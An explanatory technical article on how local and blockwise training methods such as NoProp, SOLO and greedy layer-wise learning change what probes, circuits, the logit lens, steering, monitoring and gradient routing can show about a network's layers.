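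The method also works for generating images and text. In a 12-layer language model divided into four blocks, text quality improved on one dataset, while on another, one measure was slightly better and two were slightly worse. For images, Shing and colleagues divided a 24-layer diffusion transformer trained on ImageNet into different numbers of blocks. They measured quality by FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images; lower is better.

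| Blocks | Layers per block | FID |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (end-to-end) | 24 | 12.09 |
| 2 | 12 | 9.90 |
| 3 | 8 | 11.11 |
| 4 | 6 | 11.90 |
| 6 | 4 | 14.43 |

Networks divided into two to four blocks did better than end-to-end training, and those divided into six did worse. The undivided network applies all 24 layers at every denoising step, whereas a divided network applies only the block responsible for the current noise level. Shing and colleagues suggest that specialising in a range of noise levels may help the blocks, and that too many divisions leave each block with too little capacity. The decline could also occur because each block needs several layers of composition, but we can't tell from the table whether composition or the number of weights is responsible.

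*Blockwise Flow Matching* (2025) divides an ImageNet generator in a similar way, with one block for each segment of the path from noise to image, and notes that the blocks can train separately on different processors.

In these generators the state is a noisy image, so it can carry shapes and textures from block to block, which NoProp's noisy labels can't. Natural images vary most at large scales, so increasing noise hides fine detail before it hides the overall layout. The first block receives the noisiest image and can recover only the rough layout, and later blocks fill in the detail. The designer sets this order by assigning the noise levels, and it runs from coarse to fine instead of from edges to objects.

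## What a probe shows when layers do not build on one another

Researchers often fit the same kind of probe to every layer of a network and plot its accuracy against depth. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this as localisation by comparison, because the layers from which a property is easiest to decode become candidates for closer study. People tend to conclude from such a curve that the network computes the property where accuracy rises, that the layers after the rise are more abstract than those before it, and that if a probe fails on an early layer, the network hasn't computed the property yet. All three conclusions assume that each layer builds on the previous ones.

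Even for ordinary networks, these conclusions go beyond what a probe measures. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, accept probes as evidence that a layer contains some information and as a way to compare layers, but not as evidence that the network uses the information. They also warn against concluding from low accuracy that the information is absent. An inequality that Sakamoto and Sato use in their analysis of local heads shows why success and failure differ so much. If $Y$ is the label, $Z$ the activations of a layer and $\mathcal L_{\text{probe}}$ the probe's average cross-entropy, then

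$$I(Y;Z)\ \ge\ H(Y)-\mathcal L_{\text{probe}}$$

where $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the label before one sees the activations. With ten equally common classes, $H(Y)$ is 3.32 bits. A probe with a loss of 0.5 bits shows that the layer contains at least 2.8 bits about the class. A probe that guesses at random has a loss of 3.32 bits, so the bound is zero, and that holds for any layer whatever it contains.

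### A gradual rise

In an end-to-end ResNet50, linear probe accuracy rises gradually with depth to 94.8%. Information about the label can't increase with depth, so an ideal classifier could reach at least 94.8% from any earlier block by running the rest of the network. If a linear probe fails at an early block, the information is there in a form the probe can't use.

"Not yet computed" is roughly right if it means "not yet linearly readable", but wrong if it means that the early layers have made no progress. In the multiplication network described earlier, a probe's accuracy stays at 50% until the last block, although the first two of the three blocks have already done part of the computation.

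The depth at which probe accuracy rises gives some information about how an end-to-end network solves its task. Separability in the middle layers is only a by-product of the output loss, as Alain and Bengio pointed out, so nothing forces it to appear at a particular depth. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) reports that probe accuracy on 300 classes in a ResNet-152 reached its maximum only after layer 151. A rise shows where a property becomes easy to read, but showing that a layer computes the property from earlier features requires an intervention. A rise also doesn't have to mean greater abstraction, since accuracy also improves when each layer adds another detector that works directly from the pixels.

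### An early jump and a plateau

When every layer has its own loss on the labels, probe accuracy can jump in the first few layers and then hardly change. The jump reflects the training loss, since a layer with a linear head is trained directly for a good probe score. A good score at layer 2 shows how well two layers can classify when trained to do so, but not that the network has reached a stage of processing that later layers will build on.

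If a layer was trained with a local loss that uses labels, fitting a new probe doesn't remove the labels' influence, because they have shaped the layer as well as its head. A new probe can show whether the original probe benefited from being trained alongside the layers. In *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, a probe is trained this way, but a stop-gradient keeps the labels from affecting the layers. A new probe, fitted after the layers were frozen, scored 79.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.3% on CIFAR-100, compared with 80.1% and 47.6% for the original. The original probe therefore did not owe its accuracy to having followed the layers through training.

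The plateau is hard to interpret too. In Sakamoto and Sato's layer-wise ResNet50, the classes eventually became perfectly separable on the training images. Once early layers achieve this, later layers have almost no local loss left to reduce. They may do little more than copy their input, or they may compress it, as in the tunnel of an end-to-end network. Probe accuracy can't distinguish these cases. *An unsupervised tour* makes the same point about end-to-end classifiers, where probe accuracy is the same for every layer after the plateau begins.

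A failed late probe may mean that an early layer discarded the information. This also happens in end-to-end networks, but there the output loss preserves whatever the later layers use to classify, while a local loss preserves only what helps the layer's own head. In the two-dimensional example with two circles, the first layer keeps the horizontal coordinate and loses the vertical one. A linear probe for whether a point lies above or below the centre scores 100% on the input and 50% on the first layer and every later layer. The classification task needs the vertical coordinate, but someone who assumed the network had not yet computed the property would look for it in deeper layers and never find it.

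### A rise set by the designer

Li and colleagues don't report probe curves for NoProp, but the noise formula is simple enough that we can derive one here. The derivation assumes two equally common classes with the one-hot embeddings $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and uses the noisy labels on which the blocks train, $z=\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\,u_y+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha}\,\epsilon$.

The noise is equally strong in every direction, so the best classifier chooses the class with the nearer embedding, which is the one whose entry in $z$ is larger. For an example of the first class, the difference between the two entries has mean $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}$ and variance $2(1-\bar\alpha)$. The classifier is right when this difference is positive. With $\Phi$ as the normal cumulative distribution function, the probability of that is

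$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}}{\sqrt{2(1-\bar\alpha)}}\right)=\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}/2}\right)$$

| Signal-to-noise ratio | $\bar\alpha$ | Best probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 59% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 76% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 99% |

No state is more abstract than another, even though accuracy rises gradually, as it does in an end-to-end network. Each state consists of the same two numbers with a different amount of noise. The best rule for all of them is to choose the larger entry, so a nonlinear probe would do no better. The designer can also change the shape of the curve by changing the noise schedule. Signal-to-noise ratios of 5, 7.5 and 10 give accuracies of 94%, 97% and 99%, which looks like an early jump and a plateau. With other embeddings the accuracy is $\Phi(\tfrac12\lVert u_1-u_2\rVert\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}})$, so moving the embeddings apart also raises the curve.

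Information about the label increases with depth here, which is impossible in an ordinary feedforward network. The training states form a chain that runs from deep to shallow, because adding noise to each state can produce the noisier one before it. At inference, every block can add information about the label because it receives the image again.

The curve is just as misleading about where NoProp computes the class. Suppose the first block classifies every image correctly. Its estimate $\hat u_1$ then equals the right embedding, but the update mixes this estimate with the old state and fresh noise. If the schedule sets the ratio after the first block to 0.1, a probe on the resulting state still scores only about 59%. To measure what a block has computed, one would have to probe its estimate before the update.

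### Comparing with untrained networks

The formula that produces NoProp's training states doesn't use the blocks' weights, so with fixed embeddings, a random-weight control has exactly the same probe curve as a trained network. Comparing the two networks' states at inference would be more useful, because those states depend on what the blocks have learned.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the random-weight control into a statistical test. (The title refers to a demonstration in which a standard brain-scan analysis found responses to photographs in a dead fish.) The test gives the architecture new random weights $B$ times, fits a probe each time, and compares the resulting accuracies $T_b$ with the trained network's accuracy $T$:

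$$p=\frac{1+\#\{b:T_b\ge T\}}{B+1}$$

With 100 random networks, the smallest possible $p$ is 1/101, or about 0.01.

Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing on every layer of BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random networks on any layer. For parts of speech, it could do so only on the middle layers. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it can already be read from the word embeddings and survives a pass through random layers.

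A third experiment probed the small language model Pythia-160m for the latitude and longitude of places. The embeddings alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45 (1 is a perfect prediction). This fell to about 0.38 after random layers, while trained layers did slightly better than random ones and were clearly ahead by the end. A baseline can therefore decline with depth, and when it does, even a flat curve is partly a result of learning. This could be true of the plateau in locally trained networks, but it would not show that the later layers add anything.

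For networks with local losses, randomising one layer at a time would be more informative, an option that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists. The layers below would keep their training, so the change in probe accuracy at the randomised layer would measure what that layer's own training contributes.

Training affects probe scores much more in some networks than in others. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) examined a network that learns to assemble molecules step by step. Linear probes on 32,054 molecules predicted every chemical property almost as well from an untrained copy as from the trained network, with scores at most 0.036 lower. For drug-likeness, the scores were 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. But only the trained network could generate good molecules, so the probes did not detect what it had learned.

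*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looked for features in the individual dimensions of three language models. Average scores, where 0.5 is chance, were between 0.76 and 0.84 in the trained models and between 0.60 and 0.68 in random ones. A probe that combines thousands of dimensions may therefore succeed on a random network in which hardly any single dimension is readable.

### Control tasks and the probe's capacity

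A probe can also score well because of what it learns itself. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which every word has a random but fixed label. The layer can't represent these labels as a property, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised which word has which label. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

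If a probe reaches 95% on parts of speech and 90% on random labels, its selectivity is only 5 points, and memorising words could explain most of its accuracy.

Shuffling the labels of individual examples is a weaker check. In *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026), a study of reasoning and memorisation in language models, accuracy fell to 48.75% after shuffling, which is about chance. This is some evidence against leaks between training and test data, but it doesn't rule out a probe that memorises. Such a probe would also score at chance on new examples, because their shuffled labels follow no pattern.

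Other controls test whether the property is already obvious in the input. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares its probes with classifiers that use only short sequences of characters or words, 14 surface statistics such as text length, or the average input embedding. *Excess Separability* (2026) looks for signs that a language model has seen test questions in training. It requires a comparison with the strongest classifier that can be built from surface differences between the two sets of questions. In an image network, the equivalent control would be a classifier that works directly on the pixels.

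None of these controls reveals the effect of a local label loss. The label is present and easy to read in a locally supervised layer, so selectivity should be high. The control task shows that the property comes from the layer rather than the probe, but it can't show why the property is so easy to read there.

Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. Some prefer simple probes, whose success must come mostly from the representation. Others prefer the most powerful probe available, because a weak one underestimates how much information the representation contains. A linear probe is suitable for measuring how easily a property can be read, but arguing that a layer has discarded information requires a probe strong enough to find it in forms a linear probe would miss. Wang and colleagues used convolutional networks as probes for this reason.

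*How Architecture and Training Affect TPC Representations Across Experiments* (2026) compares linear and nonlinear probes on networks that classify events recorded by time projection chambers, a kind of particle detector. The nonlinear probe did little better than the linear one on one of two nuclear-physics tasks, but considerably better on the other, especially after training. On that second task, the linear probe therefore missed part of what the network had learned.

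Barez and colleagues warn, however, that a flexible probe may compute a property from unrelated features. They recommend starting with simple probes and describe a compromise that rates a probe by both accuracy and complexity. A probe's failure on a layer is therefore informative only when several reasonable probes fail on that layer but succeed on its input.

### Properties that the loss did not ask for

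A local label loss makes labels easy to read from a layer, so probes for other properties, such as an object's position, the background, or classes not used in training, can reveal more. If an object's position can be read from a layer's input but not from its output, even with a strong probe, the layer has probably discarded that information. Masarczyk and colleagues detected the loss of information in the tunnel this way, using probes for classes the network had not learned.

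The same test separates NoProp from an ordinary hierarchy. NoProp's training states depend on the image only through the label, so a probe for the background can do no better than guess from the class. If 70% of the dogs in a dataset stand on grass, a probe for grass can be right about dogs at most 70% of the time, at every depth. In an end-to-end network, the background should be readable in early layers and may fade later. The limit is less strict for NoProp's states at inference, since a mixture of class probabilities may contain some information about the background.

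### Recovering a layer's input

A more general control asks how much of everything in a layer's input survives in its output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, applied it to nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. A convolutional filter reads one small patch of its input at a time. They recorded the patches $X$ that each layer reads, passed them through the layer, and fitted a linear decoder that turns the output back into an estimate $\hat X$. Recoverability is the share of the variance that the decoder restores in new patches:

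$$R^2=1-\frac{\mathrm{MSE}(X,\hat X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)}$$

In seven of the nine networks, recoverability was close to 1.0 in the first layer with filters larger than 1 × 1 and 0.1 to 0.4 in the last such layer. But recoverability depended more consistently on effective compression than on depth. Effective compression is the number of directions that account for 98% of the variance in the input, divided by the number of output channels. Four ResNet50 layers of identical size had recoverabilities of 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the input to the layer with 0.85 varied in about half as many directions as the inputs to the others.

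Spiridonov and colleagues also gave each layer random weights while keeping its input the same. Averaged over layers, the trained weights preserved less of the input than the random ones in 10 of 13 networks, including four trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The differences ranged from −0.103 to +0.039, and four were smaller than 0.01 in magnitude, which is about how much the choice of decoder can change the result. So the architecture and the input determine most of what a layer loses by this measure.

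A small overall difference between trained and random weights can hide larger changes in opposite directions. Copying only the singular vectors of the trained weights, which set the directions a layer responds to, raised recoverability in 11 of 13 networks. Copying only the singular values, which set how strongly it responds to each direction, lowered recoverability in all 13, as did matching how often each channel is active. In ResNet50 these effects were +0.035, −0.021 and −0.022, while the difference between fully trained and random weights was only −0.003.

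All of these networks learned end to end. The method should also work on locally trained networks, but a high value would be easy to misread, because a layer whose input has already collapsed has little information left to lose. In the example with two circles, the horizontal coordinate accounts for about 61% of the variance under the distribution that Sakamoto and Sato used, so the first layer's recoverability is about 0.61. A second layer that passes this coordinate on unchanged scores 1.0, even though the vertical coordinate can no longer be recovered.

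The last layer of a VGG16 had a recoverability of 0.98 after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.75 after training on CIFAR-100. Layers with random weights showed nearly the same difference, so it came from the inputs to the layers, probably because training on ten classes leaves fewer directions in the deep activations than training on a hundred. To detect information collapse, one should therefore look for low recoverability in an early layer, and also try to reconstruct the original image from later layers, as Wang and colleagues did.

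Recoverability also gives most weight to directions in which the input varies a lot, but a later layer may need a detail that varies little. In a simplified model of two ResNet18 layers with little noise, trained filters allowed a better reconstruction than random ones but preserved less information. Wider decoders recovered more from layers that compress their input, so the reported values are lower bounds, but the sign of the difference between trained and random weights stayed the same in 18 of 20 comparisons.

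### Retraining the layers above

If an early layer has kept information that the later layers fail to use, retraining those later layers together should recover the lost accuracy. In Sakamoto and Sato's ResNet50, retraining closed less than a fifth of the gap to end-to-end training. This result supports information collapse more directly than a probe does, because the retrained layers are far more powerful than a linear classifier and have the architecture that normally uses the information.

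The test needs a baseline, because retraining on top of frozen layers can fail even when those layers hold the necessary information. One could freeze the same number of layers in a ResNet50 trained end to end and retrain the rest from new random weights. If that network returned to its original 94.8%, retraining difficulties could not explain the layer-wise network's shortfall. If it stopped near 91%, as the layer-wise network did, the case for information collapse would be much weaker.

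In NoProp, retraining the later blocks would show little about the earlier ones. Every block receives the original image, so the retrained blocks could make up for anything missing from the state by classifying the image from scratch. Disconnecting the image from those blocks would prevent this, but accurate classification would then show only that the state contained the class.

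## What changes for circuits, feature visualisation and the choice of layer

A probe tests what one layer contains. Researchers use other interpretability methods to make claims about how layers interact, and some of these claims hold only if the network computes later features from earlier ones.

### Circuits

*Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) defines a circuit as a set of features and the weighted connections between them. Most of its examples come from InceptionV1, an ImageNet classifier. One neuron in the later middle layers detects cars by combining earlier features for windows in the upper part of its receptive field and wheels in the lower part. In an earlier layer, curve detectors take most of their input from simpler curve and line detectors. The positive weights from a simpler detector with the same orientation form a curve, and the weights from detectors of the opposite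 orientation are negative. Olah and colleagues tested this account by setting all the weights by hand, and the resulting curve detectors behaved much like the learned ones.

These explanations assume compositional dependence. If the car neuron depends on wheel detectors, removing them should weaken its response to cars. Olah and colleagues regard such predictions as a strength of circuits, because anyone can test them by editing the weights. InceptionV1's designers attached two extra classifiers partway up the network during training, so it didn't learn only from a loss at the output, but gradients from the output still reached every layer.

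In 2025 researchers at Anthropic used attribution graphs to apply the same idea to language models. They replaced a model's feed-forward layers with an approximation made of interpretable features and fixed the attention pattern for one prompt, which makes each feature's direct effect on later ones linear and easy to calculate. For a prompt asking for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also contained a route from Dallas to Austin that bypassed the Texas features.

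In a NoProp network, a car detector could still form from wheel and window detectors inside one block, but the next block would have to detect wheels again from the pixels.

The whole circuit would therefore have to fit inside one block. Olah and colleagues describe a circuit for detecting dog heads that runs through four layers. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right, which inhibit each other, and later neurons that respond to both. A block with two layers would be too short for it. A language model whose blocks each read the prompt afresh could infer that Dallas is in Texas, and from that that the state capital is Austin, only if a single block had enough layers for both steps.

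Between NoProp blocks, one can write down part of the attribution graph before training. Applying the update formula repeatedly gives the direct contribution of block $t$'s estimate to the final state:

$$a_t\,b_{t+1}b_{t+2}\cdots b_T\,\hat u_t$$

If the last two blocks raise $\bar\alpha$ from 0.2 to 0.5 and then to 0.8, their estimates have weights of 0.17 and 0.67. The noise schedule fixes these weights. An estimate also has an indirect effect because it changes what later blocks compute, and measuring that effect would require the trained network.

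Local learning with ordinary connections between blocks is a different case because later blocks can use earlier features, though it is uncertain how much they do so in language models. In *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 125 million and 400 million parameters, split into up to four blocks, each with its own next-token loss. The losses of the four blocks followed almost the same curve during training, so the later blocks barely improved on the earlier blocks' predictions. Moon and colleagues call this pattern representation myopia, and note that it doesn't prove that the first block has discarded anything. A circuit traced through such a model might mostly show later blocks passing on the first block's prediction.

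The early blocks' training objective has some effect on the loss. With four blocks and 400 million parameters, the loss was 0.075 nats per token higher than with end-to-end training. This gap fell to 0.062 when the first block also had to predict the token after next, but rose to 0.086 when every block except the last had to do so. Moon and colleagues suggest that the extra task makes the first block keep information that the many layers after it can use, whereas a block near the output has too few layers after it to benefit.

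### Feature visualisation

Feature visualisation searches for an input that strongly activates a unit. Olah and colleagues value it as causal evidence, since everything in the resulting image is there because it increased the unit's activation. The search follows the gradient from the unit back to the pixels, which exists in any differentiable network, however it was trained. One can therefore visualise a single unit without assuming compositional dependence.

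Comparing feature visualisations from different layers is riskier. A network can have wheel features in layer 2 and car features in layer 5 without building the car features from the wheel features. Only examining the weights or running an ablation can show whether it does.

In NoProp, the convolutional units receive only the image, so the usual feature visualisation method works on them. For units that combine the image with the noisy label, the label has to stay fixed during the search for an image that activates the unit. A search over both inputs might activate a "car" unit through the label alone and leave the image meaningless.

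### The logit lens

The logit lens, which Curth and colleagues used on chains of family relations, applies a language model's output layer to the residual stream partway through the network. A pseudonymous researcher, nostalgebraist, introduced it in 2020. Zhang and colleagues explain that it works because each layer adds its output to the stream. If $x^0$ is the initial state, $o_l$ the output of layer $l$ and $W$ the matrix that turns the final state into token scores, then, leaving out normalisation,

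$$Wx^L=Wx^0+\sum_{l=1}^{L}Wo_l$$

The sum holds whether or not the layers use one another's features. But the lens gives sensible predictions only if early layers represent tokens in the same coordinates as the last layer.

In *SOLO*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied this in locally trained models. They divided 24-layer transformers into two or four modules, with no gradient passing between them. Each module except the final one has an auxiliary head of two transformer layers, followed by a readout, the matrix that produces token scores. Earlier local methods give each head its own readout. In SOLO, all heads use a read-only copy of the final module's readout, which only the final loss can change. The copy reflects what the final module has learned from past examples, but carries no error signal from the current one.

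The heads predicted well at every depth in the model with 1.3 billion parameters and four modules. The table shows perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, on 27 prompts. The layer counts for SOLO include the two layers of the head.

| Layers | End-to-end, logit lens | SOLO, through its heads |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,347 | 29.4 |
| 14 | 290 | 28.4 |
| 20 | 45.9 | 29.0 |
| 24 | 19.5 | 27.8 |

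This comparison favours SOLO, because its heads were trained to make these predictions and the end-to-end model's middle layers were not. A fairer test used models with 40 million parameters and applied each model's final readout to the output of every module, without the heads. From the first module on, SOLO's top prediction matched that of an end-to-end model at the same depth in roughly 60–75% of cases. When each head had its own readout, the match rate stayed between about 10% and 25% until the last module.

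The logit lens therefore works because the modules share coordinates, and local training alone isn't enough. Another experiment confirmed this. When Yin and colleagues gave every module the same readout but rotated it differently for each one, perplexity rose from 76.2 to 89.4 in models with linear heads. Each module then had to convert what it received from the previous module into its own coordinates.

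The cautions about probes also apply to the lens. A readable early prediction in SOLO partly reflects the local loss, and an early prediction in NoProp would mostly reflect the noise schedule.

### Choosing a layer to steer or monitor

Researchers can steer a language model by adding a vector to its residual stream, for example one that makes flattery more likely. In 2023 Nina Rimsky and colleagues found that this worked best around layer 13 of 32 in a Llama 2 model. The usual explanation is that the model has formed the relevant concept by that layer and still has enough layers left to use it.

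The second half of that explanation assumes compositional dependence. A small change $\Delta h$ at layer $l$ changes the token scores by approximately

$$W(I+R_l)\,\Delta h$$

where $I$ stands for the direct path along the residual stream and $R_l$ for the effect through later layers. If no later layer used the steered feature, $R_l$ would be zero. Steering in the middle would then do the same as steering at the very end, which is to raise or lower the scores of particular tokens. $R_l$ is probably small for many features in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where skipping a layer had little effect on the ones after it.

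In a NoProp network, the noise schedule determines the best place to steer. With one-hot labels, adding 1 to a class's entry in the state shifts an ideal block's log-odds towards that class by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha}/(1-\bar\alpha)$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the noise schedule's value at the block's input. The shift is 0.56 at $\bar\alpha=0.2$ and 4.5 at $\bar\alpha=0.8$, so the same vector has about eight times as much effect late in the chain as it does early on. Steering this way can only push the network towards a class, because the state has no direction for a property such as grass or fur.

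Monitoring requires a layer that still contains the property of interest. In end-to-end language models, middle layers are often a better choice than the last layer. In a locally trained model, an early module may already have lost the property. If every block reads the input directly, a monitor on block 3 can't detect something that only block 7 extracts, so one would need a monitor inside each block.

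### Layers with a stated job

Sakamoto and Sato point out that local training could also make models more interpretable, because a designer who gives each layer its own loss can specify what that layer should do. They add that current methods mostly lose this advantage by using the same loss for every layer. *On Kernel Method-Based Connectionist Models and Supervised Deep Learning Without Backpropagation* (2018) notes that training layer by layer also gives engineers some indication of which layer is responsible when a network performs badly, which is practically impossible to find out with end-to-end training.

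We can know a layer's objective without knowing how the layer achieves it. *What should a neuron aim for?* (2024) gives individual neurons goals that people can understand, stated in terms of the information they should pass on, and distinguishes this from explaining how a network solves a particular task. Likewise, we know before training that a NoProp block has to recover the label at a certain noise level, but not whether it will recognise a dog by its ears or by the grass around it.

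O'Shea and Rajendran (2025), in *Closed-Form Feedback-Free Learning with Forward Projection*, went further and built a network whose hidden layers one can decode with a formula. The target for layer $l$ combines its input $a_{l-1}$ and the label $y$ through fixed random matrices $Q_l$ and $U_l$ and a nonlinear function $g$:

$$\tilde z_l=g(a_{l-1}Q_l)+g(yU_l)$$

Linear regression finds the weights that bring the layer's weighted sums $z_l$ closest to this target, without any signal from later layers. Afterwards one can subtract the part that comes from the input and reverse the projection of the label, which gives the layer's own prediction:

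$$\hat y_l=g^{-1}\big(z_l-g(a_{l-1}Q_l)\big)\,U_l^{+}$$

Here $U_l^{+}$ is the pseudo-inverse of $U_l$. For a single unit with $U=2$, ignoring $g$, if the input contributes 0.4 to a weighted sum of 2.0, the decoded prediction is $(2.0-0.4)/2=0.8$. The decoded prediction is unreliable if the layer fits its target badly.

O'Shea and Rajendran applied the formula to heart recordings to see which moments a network treated as signs of a heart attack. A doctor marked the relevant parts of 15 recordings. The sixth layer's decoded predictions picked out these parts with an average score of 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grad-CAM, a standard gradient-based method, scored 0.59 on networks trained by backpropagation. Scores varied by more than 0.1 between recordings, so the gap of 0.02 is not a real difference, and neither method located the signs well. The formula shows only what a layer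 predicts, not which earlier features it uses.

Few other studies directly interpret locally trained networks. The main ones are Tang and colleagues' descriptions of Forward-Forward units and the pictures of units' preferred inputs in the Greedy InfoMax and SoftHebb papers. No published study seems to trace a circuit across separately trained blocks.

### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, restrict credit assignment for a different purpose, to make a network store a particular ability in a place they have chosen. They keep backpropagation but block some gradients depending on the training example. If $a$ is a layer's activations and $m$ a mask of zeros and ones, the layer passes on

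$$m\odot a+(1-m)\odot\mathrm{StopGrad}(a)$$

The forward computation doesn't change, but the example can teach the network only through activations where $m$ is 1.

In a small test, Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and then reconstruct the images. They routed the digits 0 to 4 to one half of these numbers and 5 to 9 to the other, and penalised large activations. A separate decoder that received only the second half could reconstruct 5 to 9, but produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. An ordinary version trained on only five of the digits could also reconstruct the other five, so leaving digits out of training isn't enough to produce this separation.

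In a 20-layer language model, researchers routed the token "California" to a single dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. Related tokens such as "Sacramento" and "Oregon" became associated with the same dimension, although the researchers hadn't routed them. Adding a number to that dimension made the model write about California. The researchers didn't have to search for a layer or a direction because they had chosen both before training.

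Cloud and colleagues call this spread to related material absorption. It is useful when the labels are incomplete, but it also makes the contents of the chosen region less certain. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they routed 20 tokens related to virology to 80 neurons in each of eight layers and later deleted those neurons. The loss rose by 1.69 on biology texts relevant to weapons and by 1.94 on ordinary web text, so the region was important for much more than virology. After brief retraining on ordinary text and two of the biology texts, the loss was still 0.18 above its original level on the biology texts and 0.03 above it on web text. The model had recovered most of its general ability but less of its knowledge of virology.

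Deleting a region is harmless only if the rest of the network doesn't depend on it. Gradient routing controls where learning happens, but later layers can still learn to use the region's output. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) found this problem when it used masked gradients to confine memorised text to certain neurons. The model did worse than an ordinary one even with those neurons in place, and the damage from removing them grew as training went on. *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) reports that a model trained with the original form of gradient routing finished with about the same loss that a model trained on loosely filtered data had reached a fifth of the way through training. It proposes a variant that better balances removing a subject with keeping other knowledge.

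*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) addresses the dependence in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small networks called experts. Hazardous text updates only a set of removable experts, which the router can't choose for general text. The remaining experts therefore learn to handle general text without the removable ones.

### Do leading language models use local learning?

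There is no sign that any leading language model was trained without end-to-end backpropagation. In September 2026, Yin and colleagues described backpropagation as the way large language models are trained, and knew of no earlier billion-parameter model pretrained by local learning. The Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 technical reports describe training in which gradients travel back through the whole model. The makers of closed models publish less, so the conclusion is an inference for those models.

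For now, local learning is relevant to interpreting deployed systems mainly as a way to test the assumptions behind interpretability methods. Those assumptions can also fail in models trained end to end, as the weak dependence between Llama's later layers shows.

This could change, because SOLO performed nearly as well as backpropagation. In models with 2 billion parameters, perplexity on Wikipedia text was 21.57 with two modules, 22.21 with four and 20.93 with end-to-end training. Average accuracy on six standard tasks was 45.8%, 45.3% and 46.1% respectively. Yin and colleagues trained these models on 15 billion tokens, about a thousandth of what Meta used for Llama 3, and didn't test fine-tuning or mixture-of-experts models.

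Local learning is attractive in practice because it uses less memory and reduces waiting. On eight processors, SOLO cut peak activation memory from 17.4 to 2.5 GB and made training up to 1.44 times as fast. When Yin and colleagues slowed the connection between two processors to one gigabit per second, backpropagation lost 51% of its speed and SOLO lost 1.2%. Local learning may therefore appeal first to groups that train a model across distant or poorly connected machines. Each module in these experiments still had 6 to 12 layers trained together, so ordinary circuits could form inside it. The boundaries between modules would be the first places to check whether later features still depend on earlier ones.
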